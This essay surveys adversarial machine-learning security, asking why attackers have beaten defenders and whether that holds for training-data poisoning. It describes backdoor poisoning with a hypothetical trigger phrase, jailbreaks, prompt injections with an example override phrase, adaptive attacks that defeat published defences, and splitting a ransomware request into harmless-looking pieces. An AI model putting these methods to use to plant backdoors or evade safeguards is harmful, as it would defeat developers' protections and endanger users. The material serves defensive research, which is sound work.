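# Why attackers have usually beaten defenders in machine-learning security, and whether the same holds for poisoned training data

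## Attacks on machine-learning systems and how defences are tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. The attacks exploit the learning itself, not a bug in the surrounding software. An attacker chooses an input, or a piece of training data, that causes a model that works well on ordinary cases to do something its developer did not intend. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable. Ten years later, another group found that image-recognition networks would mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see, and interest grew quickly. The field now includes large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

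The attacker is whoever tries to make a model misbehave, and the defender is whoever builds or trains it. These terms imply no moral judgement, so an engineer probing her own company's chatbot counts as an attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) distinguished attacks that alter what a system learns from attacks that only send inputs to a system that has already learned. Attackers have many opportunities to alter what a language model learns, because its training data comes largely from the open web.

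### From web pages to a working assistant

Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add code, scientific papers and crawls they buy from other firms. They then curate the data, using software to extract the text of each page, remove duplicates and filter out what looks like junk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, gives unusually full figures for this process. Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The English text in these pages came to about 111 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the original 111 trillion.

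Very little of this filtering is designed to find attackers. The rules and classifiers look for text worth learning from, and the steps closest to security are fairly crude. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, applied a blacklist of spam and adult sites, which removed about 5% of the documents left after deduplication. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocked known malicious domains and ran a classifier for prohibited content. These steps catch sites already on a list or text that looks objectionable, so a competent page about gardening on an unlisted site would presumably pass even if an attacker wrote it.

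In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of all this text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published their models along with the data and recipes, so the stages are easy to follow. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion, dropping web pages that scored badly for quality and including the best-scoring ones up to seven times. The next stage, midtraining, used a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering.

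Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Ettinger and colleagues used examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass some check. Developers also use this stage to teach a model which requests to refuse. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and people choose that data more carefully.

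Finally, a company puts the model into a product. The product often includes retrieval, in which a search component finds documents relevant to the user's question and places them in the model's input with the question. If the model can also act, by sending email or running code, the product is an agent, and the results of each action are added to the model's input.

### Where each attack enters

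In data poisoning, which comes earliest, the attacker places or alters training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can publish pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes another method. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Post-training is also exposed, since developers may gather its data from many human contributors.

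*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by the attacker's goal. The first makes a model worse overall, the second makes it wrong about particular inputs, and the third plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Backdoors have drawn a great deal of attention.

Suppose an attacker wants chatbots to rhyme whenever a user mentions the phrase "marzipan lighthouse". They publish several hundred web pages about recipes, train times and football, each of which reads normally until the phrase appears and then continues in couplets. A model in pretraining learns to predict what text comes next, so these pages teach it to follow the phrase with verse. Hardly anyone else on the web uses the phrase, so the rest of the training data contains almost nothing to contradict this pattern.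 If the model learns the pattern, it will answer a question about train times in prose unless the user includes the phrase, and the developer can test it on ten thousand ordinary questions without noticing anything. An attacker could use the same method to plant a harmful behaviour, such as a habit of writing insecure code.

The other attacks target the model after it has been trained. An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Examples include the changed spam emails of 2004 and the doctored stop signs that vision systems have mistaken for speed-limit signs.

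The two most important attacks on language models in use are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what its developer trained it to refuse, so the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use the shorter term more broadly. They attribute the weakness to the design of language models, which take in data and instructions through the same channel. An assistant told to summarise a web page receives the user's request and the page as one run of text, so it can follow a sentence in the page as an instruction.

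Output manipulation also goes through retrieved content, but it needs no hidden instruction. The attacker changes what the model tells users by changing that content. For example, a hotel owner who posts twenty glowing reviews presented as independent may get an assistant to recommend the hotel, even though the assistant summarises its sources accurately. If a later crawl collects those reviews for training, they become poisoned data for a future model. Removing the pages ends the manipulation once the search component stops returning them, but it does not remove whatever a model has already learned from them.

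### Stating the threat and scoring the defence

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for agents that operate a web browser, and its threat model is clear. The attacker may change a pop-up and the look of pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent's prompt or internal parameters, or the defence.

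*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the text it produces. In all three cases, the paper assumes that the attacker has plenty of computing power and, following an old convention in security, knows how the system works. The convention is meant to test the defence itself, so that it doesn't pass only because the attacker was ignorant or poorly funded.

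How hard a model seems to poison depends heavily on how the threat model defines the attacker's share of the training data. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, since 0.1% of 6 billion tokens is 6 million tokens, while 0.1% of 260 billion is 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on datasets across that range and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes. Poisoning the largest model therefore looks much easier than the percentage assumption suggests.

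Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. Because this is a rate per attempt, even a low rate can be dangerous when the attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds 1% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a backdoor, an attempt is an input that contains the trigger. Careful experimenters also check how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, because users would soon complain if it appeared at random.

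Defences also block some harmless material, and Huang and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit these false positives. They poisoned SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's mail, with messages full of ordinary words. After training on these, the filter treated legitimate email as spam. A user who keeps losing real mail is likely to switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements.

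When poisoned pages are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more innocent pages than poisoned ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 97 billion pages that Reflection had after removing exact copies were poisoned. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would also flag about 970 million innocent pages, nearly a million for each poisoned page. Nobody could review that many by hand. Discarding them all without review might do little harm if the errors were random, since curation already discards most of the web, but filters do not err at random. When Reflection applied a standard set of quality rules to the technical web text in its final mix, the rules would have removed 80–88% of it, about 1.8 trillion tokens of the mathematics, science and code that the company most wanted to keep.

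### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The choice of test attacks can matter more than any of this. For example, a company whose assistant reads incoming email might collect 100 known prompt injections and build a filter that blocks any message containing one of several telltale phrases, such as "disregard your earlier instructions". If the filter stops 99 of the 100 and the assistant obeys whatever gets through, the company will announce an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker who has worked out what the filter looks for could then rewrite all 100 messages as polite office requests without those phrases. The filter would stop none of them, and the success rate would be 100%.

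The filter was the same in both tests. The first test was static, meaning it measured how well the filter did against a fixed list of attacks, all written before the defence existed. The second used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In practice, a person or program usually tries some inputs, sees how the defended system responds, revises the ones that came closest to working, and repeats. Spammers were doing this by hand twenty years ago. Biggio and Roli recount that they moved their text into images once filters could read text, and that once filters could read text in images, spammers added visual noise.

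*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones; on a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked strongest in the static test let through as many as half of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who put more effort into fitting attacks to each defence, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve they tried. That extra effort probably explains some of the difference between the two results. This is a reason to treat any adaptive score as a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed, since a failed attack may only mean that the tester gave up too early.

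A defence can survive adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds, and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the check only had to keep a few embedded secrets out of the replies, and most of what people want from a defence is harder to write as a rule.

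Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks on finished models, where the attacker can study a fixed target and try again after each failure. Attackers have mostly won under those conditions. A poisoner has to publish the pages before the model exists, usually without knowing which filters the developer will use, and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. It is therefore unclear whether poisoners should be expected to win too.

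## The record of broken defences

The claim that attackers have mostly won rests on a series of re-evaluations, in which researchers design an attack for each of a set of defences published by other people. These attacks broke most of the defences, but "broken" covers anything from a defence that stopped nothing to one that performed less well than originally reported. A few kinds of defence have held up.

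### Image classifiers

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Six worked much less well than their creators believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Against attacks designed for the detector, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

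One detector was a network retrained with an extra category for adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only 10% more than before, on average.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered all nine that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but came with no mathematical proof (one of the nine was a detection method that hadn't been proposed as a defence). Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the network's error. Seven of the nine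 defences worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Standard attacks then failed to find adversarial examples, although these still existed.

Athalye and colleagues found ways to approximate the missing gradients, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. A defence that randomly resized and padded each image had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original paper, and the new attack reduced that to 0%. PixelDefend tries to clean an image before the network classifies it, and its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, still classified 55% of attacked digits correctly.

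The obvious remedy was for researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and his colleagues then picked thirteen defences from three top conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea, and got around all of them. One detector, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught no adversarial images. The attacks needed no new techniques. Often the researchers who built a defence had tested it with an adaptive attack made for someone else's, without working out how to change the attack for their own.

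Twelve of the thirteen groups that proposed the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the other group didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they allowed that some of the underlying techniques might still be useful. But their attacks reduced most of the thirteen defences to the accuracy of an undefended model.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) covers a broader range of defences and reports less dramatic failures. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, which needs no tuning, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but one of the models did worse than their papers reported, but the drop exceeded 10% for only 13 of them. Most of the defences were therefore weaker than claimed but still provided some robustness, at least against an automatic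 test.

### Language models

Language models brought a new set of defences, but Nasr and colleagues argue that the testing in 2025 was worse than it had been for image classifiers ten years earlier. Most authors tested their defences either with old attacks or with a general-purpose attack program that they had not adjusted to the defence.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 benchmark cases. Their agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and they assumed the attacker had full access to both the model and the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One defence, a small model trained to recognise injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent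 and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

Some of the defences' apparent failure on the Llama agent probably reflects how weak the original attacks were. Those attacks succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defence, so an attack that succeeds more than 50% of the time with a defence in place is much stronger overall, not just better at evading the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences to cover the main approaches. Several had seemed to stop almost every attack. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's request, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks. The reported figure for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2%. The table gives the success rates of the adaptive attacks.

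| Approach | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra, marked or repeated text in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tried; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A check that relies on something hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, every case tried; MELON, 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

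These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the contestants collectively succeeded in every one. Because this is a group result, it doesn't show that a typical contestant beat the program. But the crowd is probably the more realistic threat to anyone relying on a defence.

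Attack success rates against commercial models are far lower when the attacker is a program with only a few tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds per contest and could see the results of its earlier attempts, while the defending model started afresh each round. In the first round, no attacks succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4, and 1% succeeded against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the attacker had won 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and these rates were still rising.

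Some of that increase would happen without any learning, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each give about a 14% chance of at least one success. A control experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence of learning. Attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't see it won none of 36 with the same number of tries.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that instructed the model to trust its main task over later additions that contradicted it cut the attack success rate on six scenarios from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in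 the two scenarios that relied on fake authority but had no effect in the scenario about keeping a secret.

The 8–17% range is not a reliable measure of how vulnerable these models are. The attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks, 15 rounds is not many, and no human took part. The defending models also had no tools to misuse, so the scenarios were simpler than much of what agents do.

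### Defences that have held up

Among the image defences, the main exception is adversarial training. At each step of training, a program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the altered image its correct label. In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

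max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over every change δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and L is the error. The network trains against the worst change the program can find within the limit ε, and the program searches again as the network improves.

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested, only the two that used adversarial training lived up to their claims. Even the stronger of these classified only 47% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. An ordinary network gets almost no images right under that attack, compared with about 95% when they are unaltered.

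Adding more defences has sometimes made a network easier to attack. One paper reported 80% accuracy after combining adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that the new encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another combination from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

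Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because it searches for a harmful change to each image inside the training loop. If the search takes seven steps, each image needs roughly eight passes through the network instead of one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the network may also need to be much larger, which makes the relative amount of computation "even more extreme". A network trained against small changes to every pixel may also gain little protection against large changes to a few pixels.

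This narrowness is a serious problem for language models. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train on attacks generated beforehand, and Nasr and colleagues compare their failure to that of early image defences trained the same way. Generating fresh attacks during training might help, but a jailbreak can be any text, so there is no natural equivalent of "3% per pixel" to limit the search.

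Certified defences go further than adversarial training and come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. A cleverer attack cannot break such a proof, although an attacker can make a kind of change that it doesn't cover. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no change to the image smaller than

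R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

If σ is 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the top answer wins 99% of the time and the runner-up 1%, then R is about 0.58. R is a straight-line distance across all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the guarantee covers a change of about 1% to every value at once. The attacks described above could change each value by 3%. More noise would extend the guarantee but also make the images harder to recognise.

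That trade-off helps explain why, in 2020, Croce and Hein judged certified defences not yet competitive with adversarial training against large changes on CIFAR-10. Certification also takes more computation at run time, since the defender has to classify many noisy copies to estimate the probabilities, and the guarantee holds only with the statistical confidence that this sampling gives. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their study, so their results aren't evidence against certification. But a proof about distances between images helps little against a prompt injection, which may add a whole paragraph.

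For language models, the strongest results come from layered classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and stop it if it turns dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's messages and the model's replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or by having the model disguise its answer. The newer version evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it. A probe that needs very little compute checks the protected model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses their combined score to decide whether to block.

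Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to try to break this system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got all eight answered. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The original system had refused 0.38% and required 23% more computing. The new one needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as its immediate predecessor.

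Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four. The drop is encouraging, but with so few vulnerabilities, some of it could be luck. A footnote gives another reason for caution. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on all the test questions) for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

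In February 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, described an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers.

Still, one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours is a very different outcome from a success rate above 90%, and it is unclear why layers helped so much here. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combinations of weak image defences were not significantly harder to beat than their parts, and Nasr and colleagues also got past stacked detectors. One possible reason is that the layers in Anthropic's system fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of the probe and the larger classifier than between those of two ordinary classifiers, although they tested only stored jailbreaks, not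 fresh ones. The system's narrow subject probably matters more, because a classifier that looks for weapons chemistry has a far clearer target than one that must recognise any instruction a user didn't intend.

An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise the conversation. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

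### From research defences to products

Most of the broken defences were research prototypes, and the specialists who broke them often had the code. These failures may therefore be weak evidence of how well a product would withstand outsiders without that access.

The re-evaluators probably did not just choose easy targets. Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors from the earliest papers without picking among them, and Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose which defences to test, but they reported on all of their initial choices.

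Attackers have also succeeded without full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner evaded detectors without access to the trained detector. Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% success rate against MELON before giving their attack program any knowledge of how MELON worked, and their contestants had only limited information. AISI's attack needed even less knowledge. Knowing the design makes an attack quicker and more reliable, but keeping it secret wouldn't have protected most of these defences.

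There is less direct evidence on deployed systems, but it also suggests that they can be broken. Attacks on Model Armor, a commercial Google product, succeeded more than 90% of the time. AISI says it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, although some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break. A researcher on that work said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the public evidence is hard to interpret, because social media makes jailbreaking look very easy and some company papers make it look hard. The researcher also described finding attacks on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and working with the companies to fix them. Unlike a published defence, a product can be changed the week after someone breaks it.

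None of these studies measures how often real attackers succeed. A real service may close an account after many blocked messages, which the benchmarks don't simulate, and most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are not experts with automated tools. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend keeping detectors as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The record strongly supports the prediction that a new defence with excellent scores against a fixed list of attacks will do badly once someone competent designs an attack for it. It is much weaker evidence that a product with several layers of protection is as easy to misuse as one with none.

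The record also offers little evidence about attackers who, like poisoners, cannot practise on their target. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests without changes. The inputs worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten. Against the other two models they worked 12% of the time, though this varied widely. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Much of the attackers' success in this record seems to depend on being able to practise on the finished system.

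## Why moving second is an advantage

A defender normally has to commit first. A company trains a model, adds filters and releases the result, or a researcher publishes a defence along with its code. The attacker then studies the defence and chooses an attack that suits it. The defender can release a new version, but the attacker can then study and adapt to that one too.

This has happened in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, though it did not play Go well. It set up positions that KataGo misjudged badly, typically ones where KataGo's stones were joined in a ring.

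Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the two sides in turn for nine rounds. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. The next attacker, trained against that version, usually beat it, at least when KataGo did not search far ahead. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games against a KataGo that searched very deeply. That attacker had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender.

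### The order-of-moves inequality

Game theory gives a general form of this advantage. Let L(d, a) be the defender's loss when the defender uses defence d and the attacker uses attack a. Then

min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of L(d, a)]

On the left, the defender commits first and picks the defence whose worst case is least bad. On the right, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply. A defender can never guarantee a better result by committing first than it gets by choosing after the attacker, because once it has seen the attack it can still use the defence it would have committed to.

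The gap can be as large as possible, but the inequality doesn't show how large it is. Suppose there are three attacks and three defences, each numbered 1 to 3, and each defence stops every attack except the one with the same number.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | Attacker wins | Stopped | Stopped |
| Defence 2 | Stopped | Attacker wins | Stopped |
| Defence 3 | Stopped | Stopped | Attacker wins |

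If the attacker moves second, they always win, because they can see the defender's choice and respond to it, for example by using Attack 2 against Defence 2. If the attacker moves first and uses Attack 2, the defender sees this and uses Defence 1 or 3, so the attacker always loses. If neither sees the other's choice and the defender picks at random, the attacker wins one time in three, whichever attack they use.

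The one-in-three result holds even if the two sides choose at different times. The defender could choose on Monday and the attacker on Friday, and the odds would be the same as long as the defender's choice stayed secret. Going second helps the attacker only because it usually means knowing the defence.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, for attacks on classifiers, the order of moves doesn't affect the average loss if both sides may choose at random. The attacker may know how likely the defender is to pick each classifier, but not which one it has picked this time. In their small example, an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input if the defender always uses that one, but a defender who tosses a coin between them is wrong only three-quarters of the time.

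### Secrecy, retries and rehearsal

That result seems to be a reason to make defences unpredictable, and Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) drew this conclusion in *Randomization matters*. They reported that a randomised mix of classifiers kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But these figures are averages over single attempts, which are the wrong measure if the attacker can keep trying.

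In the three-by-three game, suppose the defender secretly picks one defence and keeps it. An attacker who can see whether each attempt worked will try the three attacks in turn and succeed by the third. If the defender instead picks at random before each attempt, the attacker can repeat the same attack, with a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and about a 98% chance in ten. Both policies almost always fail if the attacker can retry many times, so limiting the number of attempts may help the defender more than any amount of unpredictability.

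*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls the second problem the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The paper compares ordinary randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise every time. The ordinary version was always weaker against an attacker who simply resubmitted the same image.

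They also doubt that randomness added much robustness. With as few as five noisy copies of each image, the two versions of smoothing were equally robust to a standard attack. Another defence, which cleans images with a separate model, kept 88% accuracy with random noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern, and 88% with three patterns used in rotation.

Secrecy still helps the defender, since Nasr and colleagues did better against MELON once their attack program had information about how MELON worked. But most of the program's success came from trying attacks, scoring them and revising them, which requires only some sign of whether an attempt has worked. AISI had only that kind of feedback when it attacked Anthropic's classifiers.

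An attacker who can't practise freely on the target may be able to practise on a copy. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot describe a defender who hides the model's gradient by reporting only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". The attacker can send the model chosen pictures, record its labels and train a substitute on them, then use the substitute's gradient to develop an attack. Very often the attack also works on the original model.

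An attack developed on a copy of the target works better the more closely the copy resembles the target. Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Attacks on language models transferred much less reliably when Jain and colleagues replayed them.

### Covering every input

Moving second doesn't help an attacker against a defence that stops every attack. If the three-by-three game had a fourth defence that stopped all three attacks, the defender could announce it in advance and still win. Goodfellow and Papernot point to cryptography as a field where defenders are in roughly this position. Under reasonable assumptions, a sender can transmit a message that an attacker can't read, even if the attacker knows the algorithm.

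Machine learning has nothing as dependable. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that this is because a model has to give a good output for every possible input, but models work well on only a very small share of them. There are far too many inputs to check. If an attacker may move each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values up or down by at most 8 steps on a 256-step scale, that one picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

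Testing can't cover every input an attacker might choose, so a defender needs a mathematical argument that rules out whole sets of inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot thought researchers lacked the tools to make one. Certified defences have since supplied such arguments, but only for small changes to an input. Goodfellow and Papernot compare defence without these arguments to a game of whack-a-mole. For example, a model trained on fast, one-step attacks learns to resist them, but a slower attack that takes many steps usually fools it.

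Software security has the same imbalance, which Anderson illustrates with a numerical example in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, who is defending the program with a large staff, gets 10 million hours of testing, 10,000 times as many as Paddy. He finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Paddy's bug is not among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which seems to be a slip, and the corrected figures make his point stronger.)

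Anderson also says that defenders may overcome this disadvantage if a single fix removes a whole class of bugs, or if the designer makes the security-critical part small enough to check completely. The application code that kept secrets out of a model's replies succeeded in the second way.

Nobody has found an equivalent for a large neural network, even in Go, where the rules limit an attacker to a few hundred legal moves per turn. The version of KataGo that came out of the nine rounds beat all the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against it, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. The new attacker used another variation on the ring of stones and won 81% of games when KataGo searched a moderate distance ahead. Human players find the variations similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular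 rings without learning the general idea.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

Go has an exact rule for who has won, so uncertainty about what a Go program should do can't explain its failures. Language models do have that uncertainty, in addition to the other problems. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it makes the security of language models harder to define, achieve and measure than the security of image classifiers. An altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can say exactly what the right answer is and limit the attacker to small changes. "Harmful" has no exact definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that judge may count a harmless answer as a successful attack, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

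Better judges might not solve this. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that whether an output is permissible, based on its meaning, can be undecidable, so no program could give the right answer in every case. An attacker can also assemble something forbidden from permitted pieces. For example, they might ask for code that lists every file on a computer, then for code that encrypts a file, and then for a window that displays a payment request. Each piece has ordinary uses, but together they form the outline of a ransomware program.

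Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are hard to prevent because there are too many ways to express forbidden information, including as a series of innocent questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images because a model should not give out certain information in any context.

The lack of a definition also hurts attackers who rely on automated search, because they have no exact score to maximise. This is one reason people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. But I expect the lack of a definition to hurt defenders more, because an attacker can recognise a useful answer when they see it, while a defender has to write the rule or train the judge before the answer exists.

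### If the attacker had to move first

Poisoners place their data before the model exists, so these causes may not all apply to them. They would mostly lose the ability to retry attacks directly, since nobody can query a model that hasn't been trained yet. They could still rehearse by training a small model on similar public data, but they would have to guess what the real system will look like.

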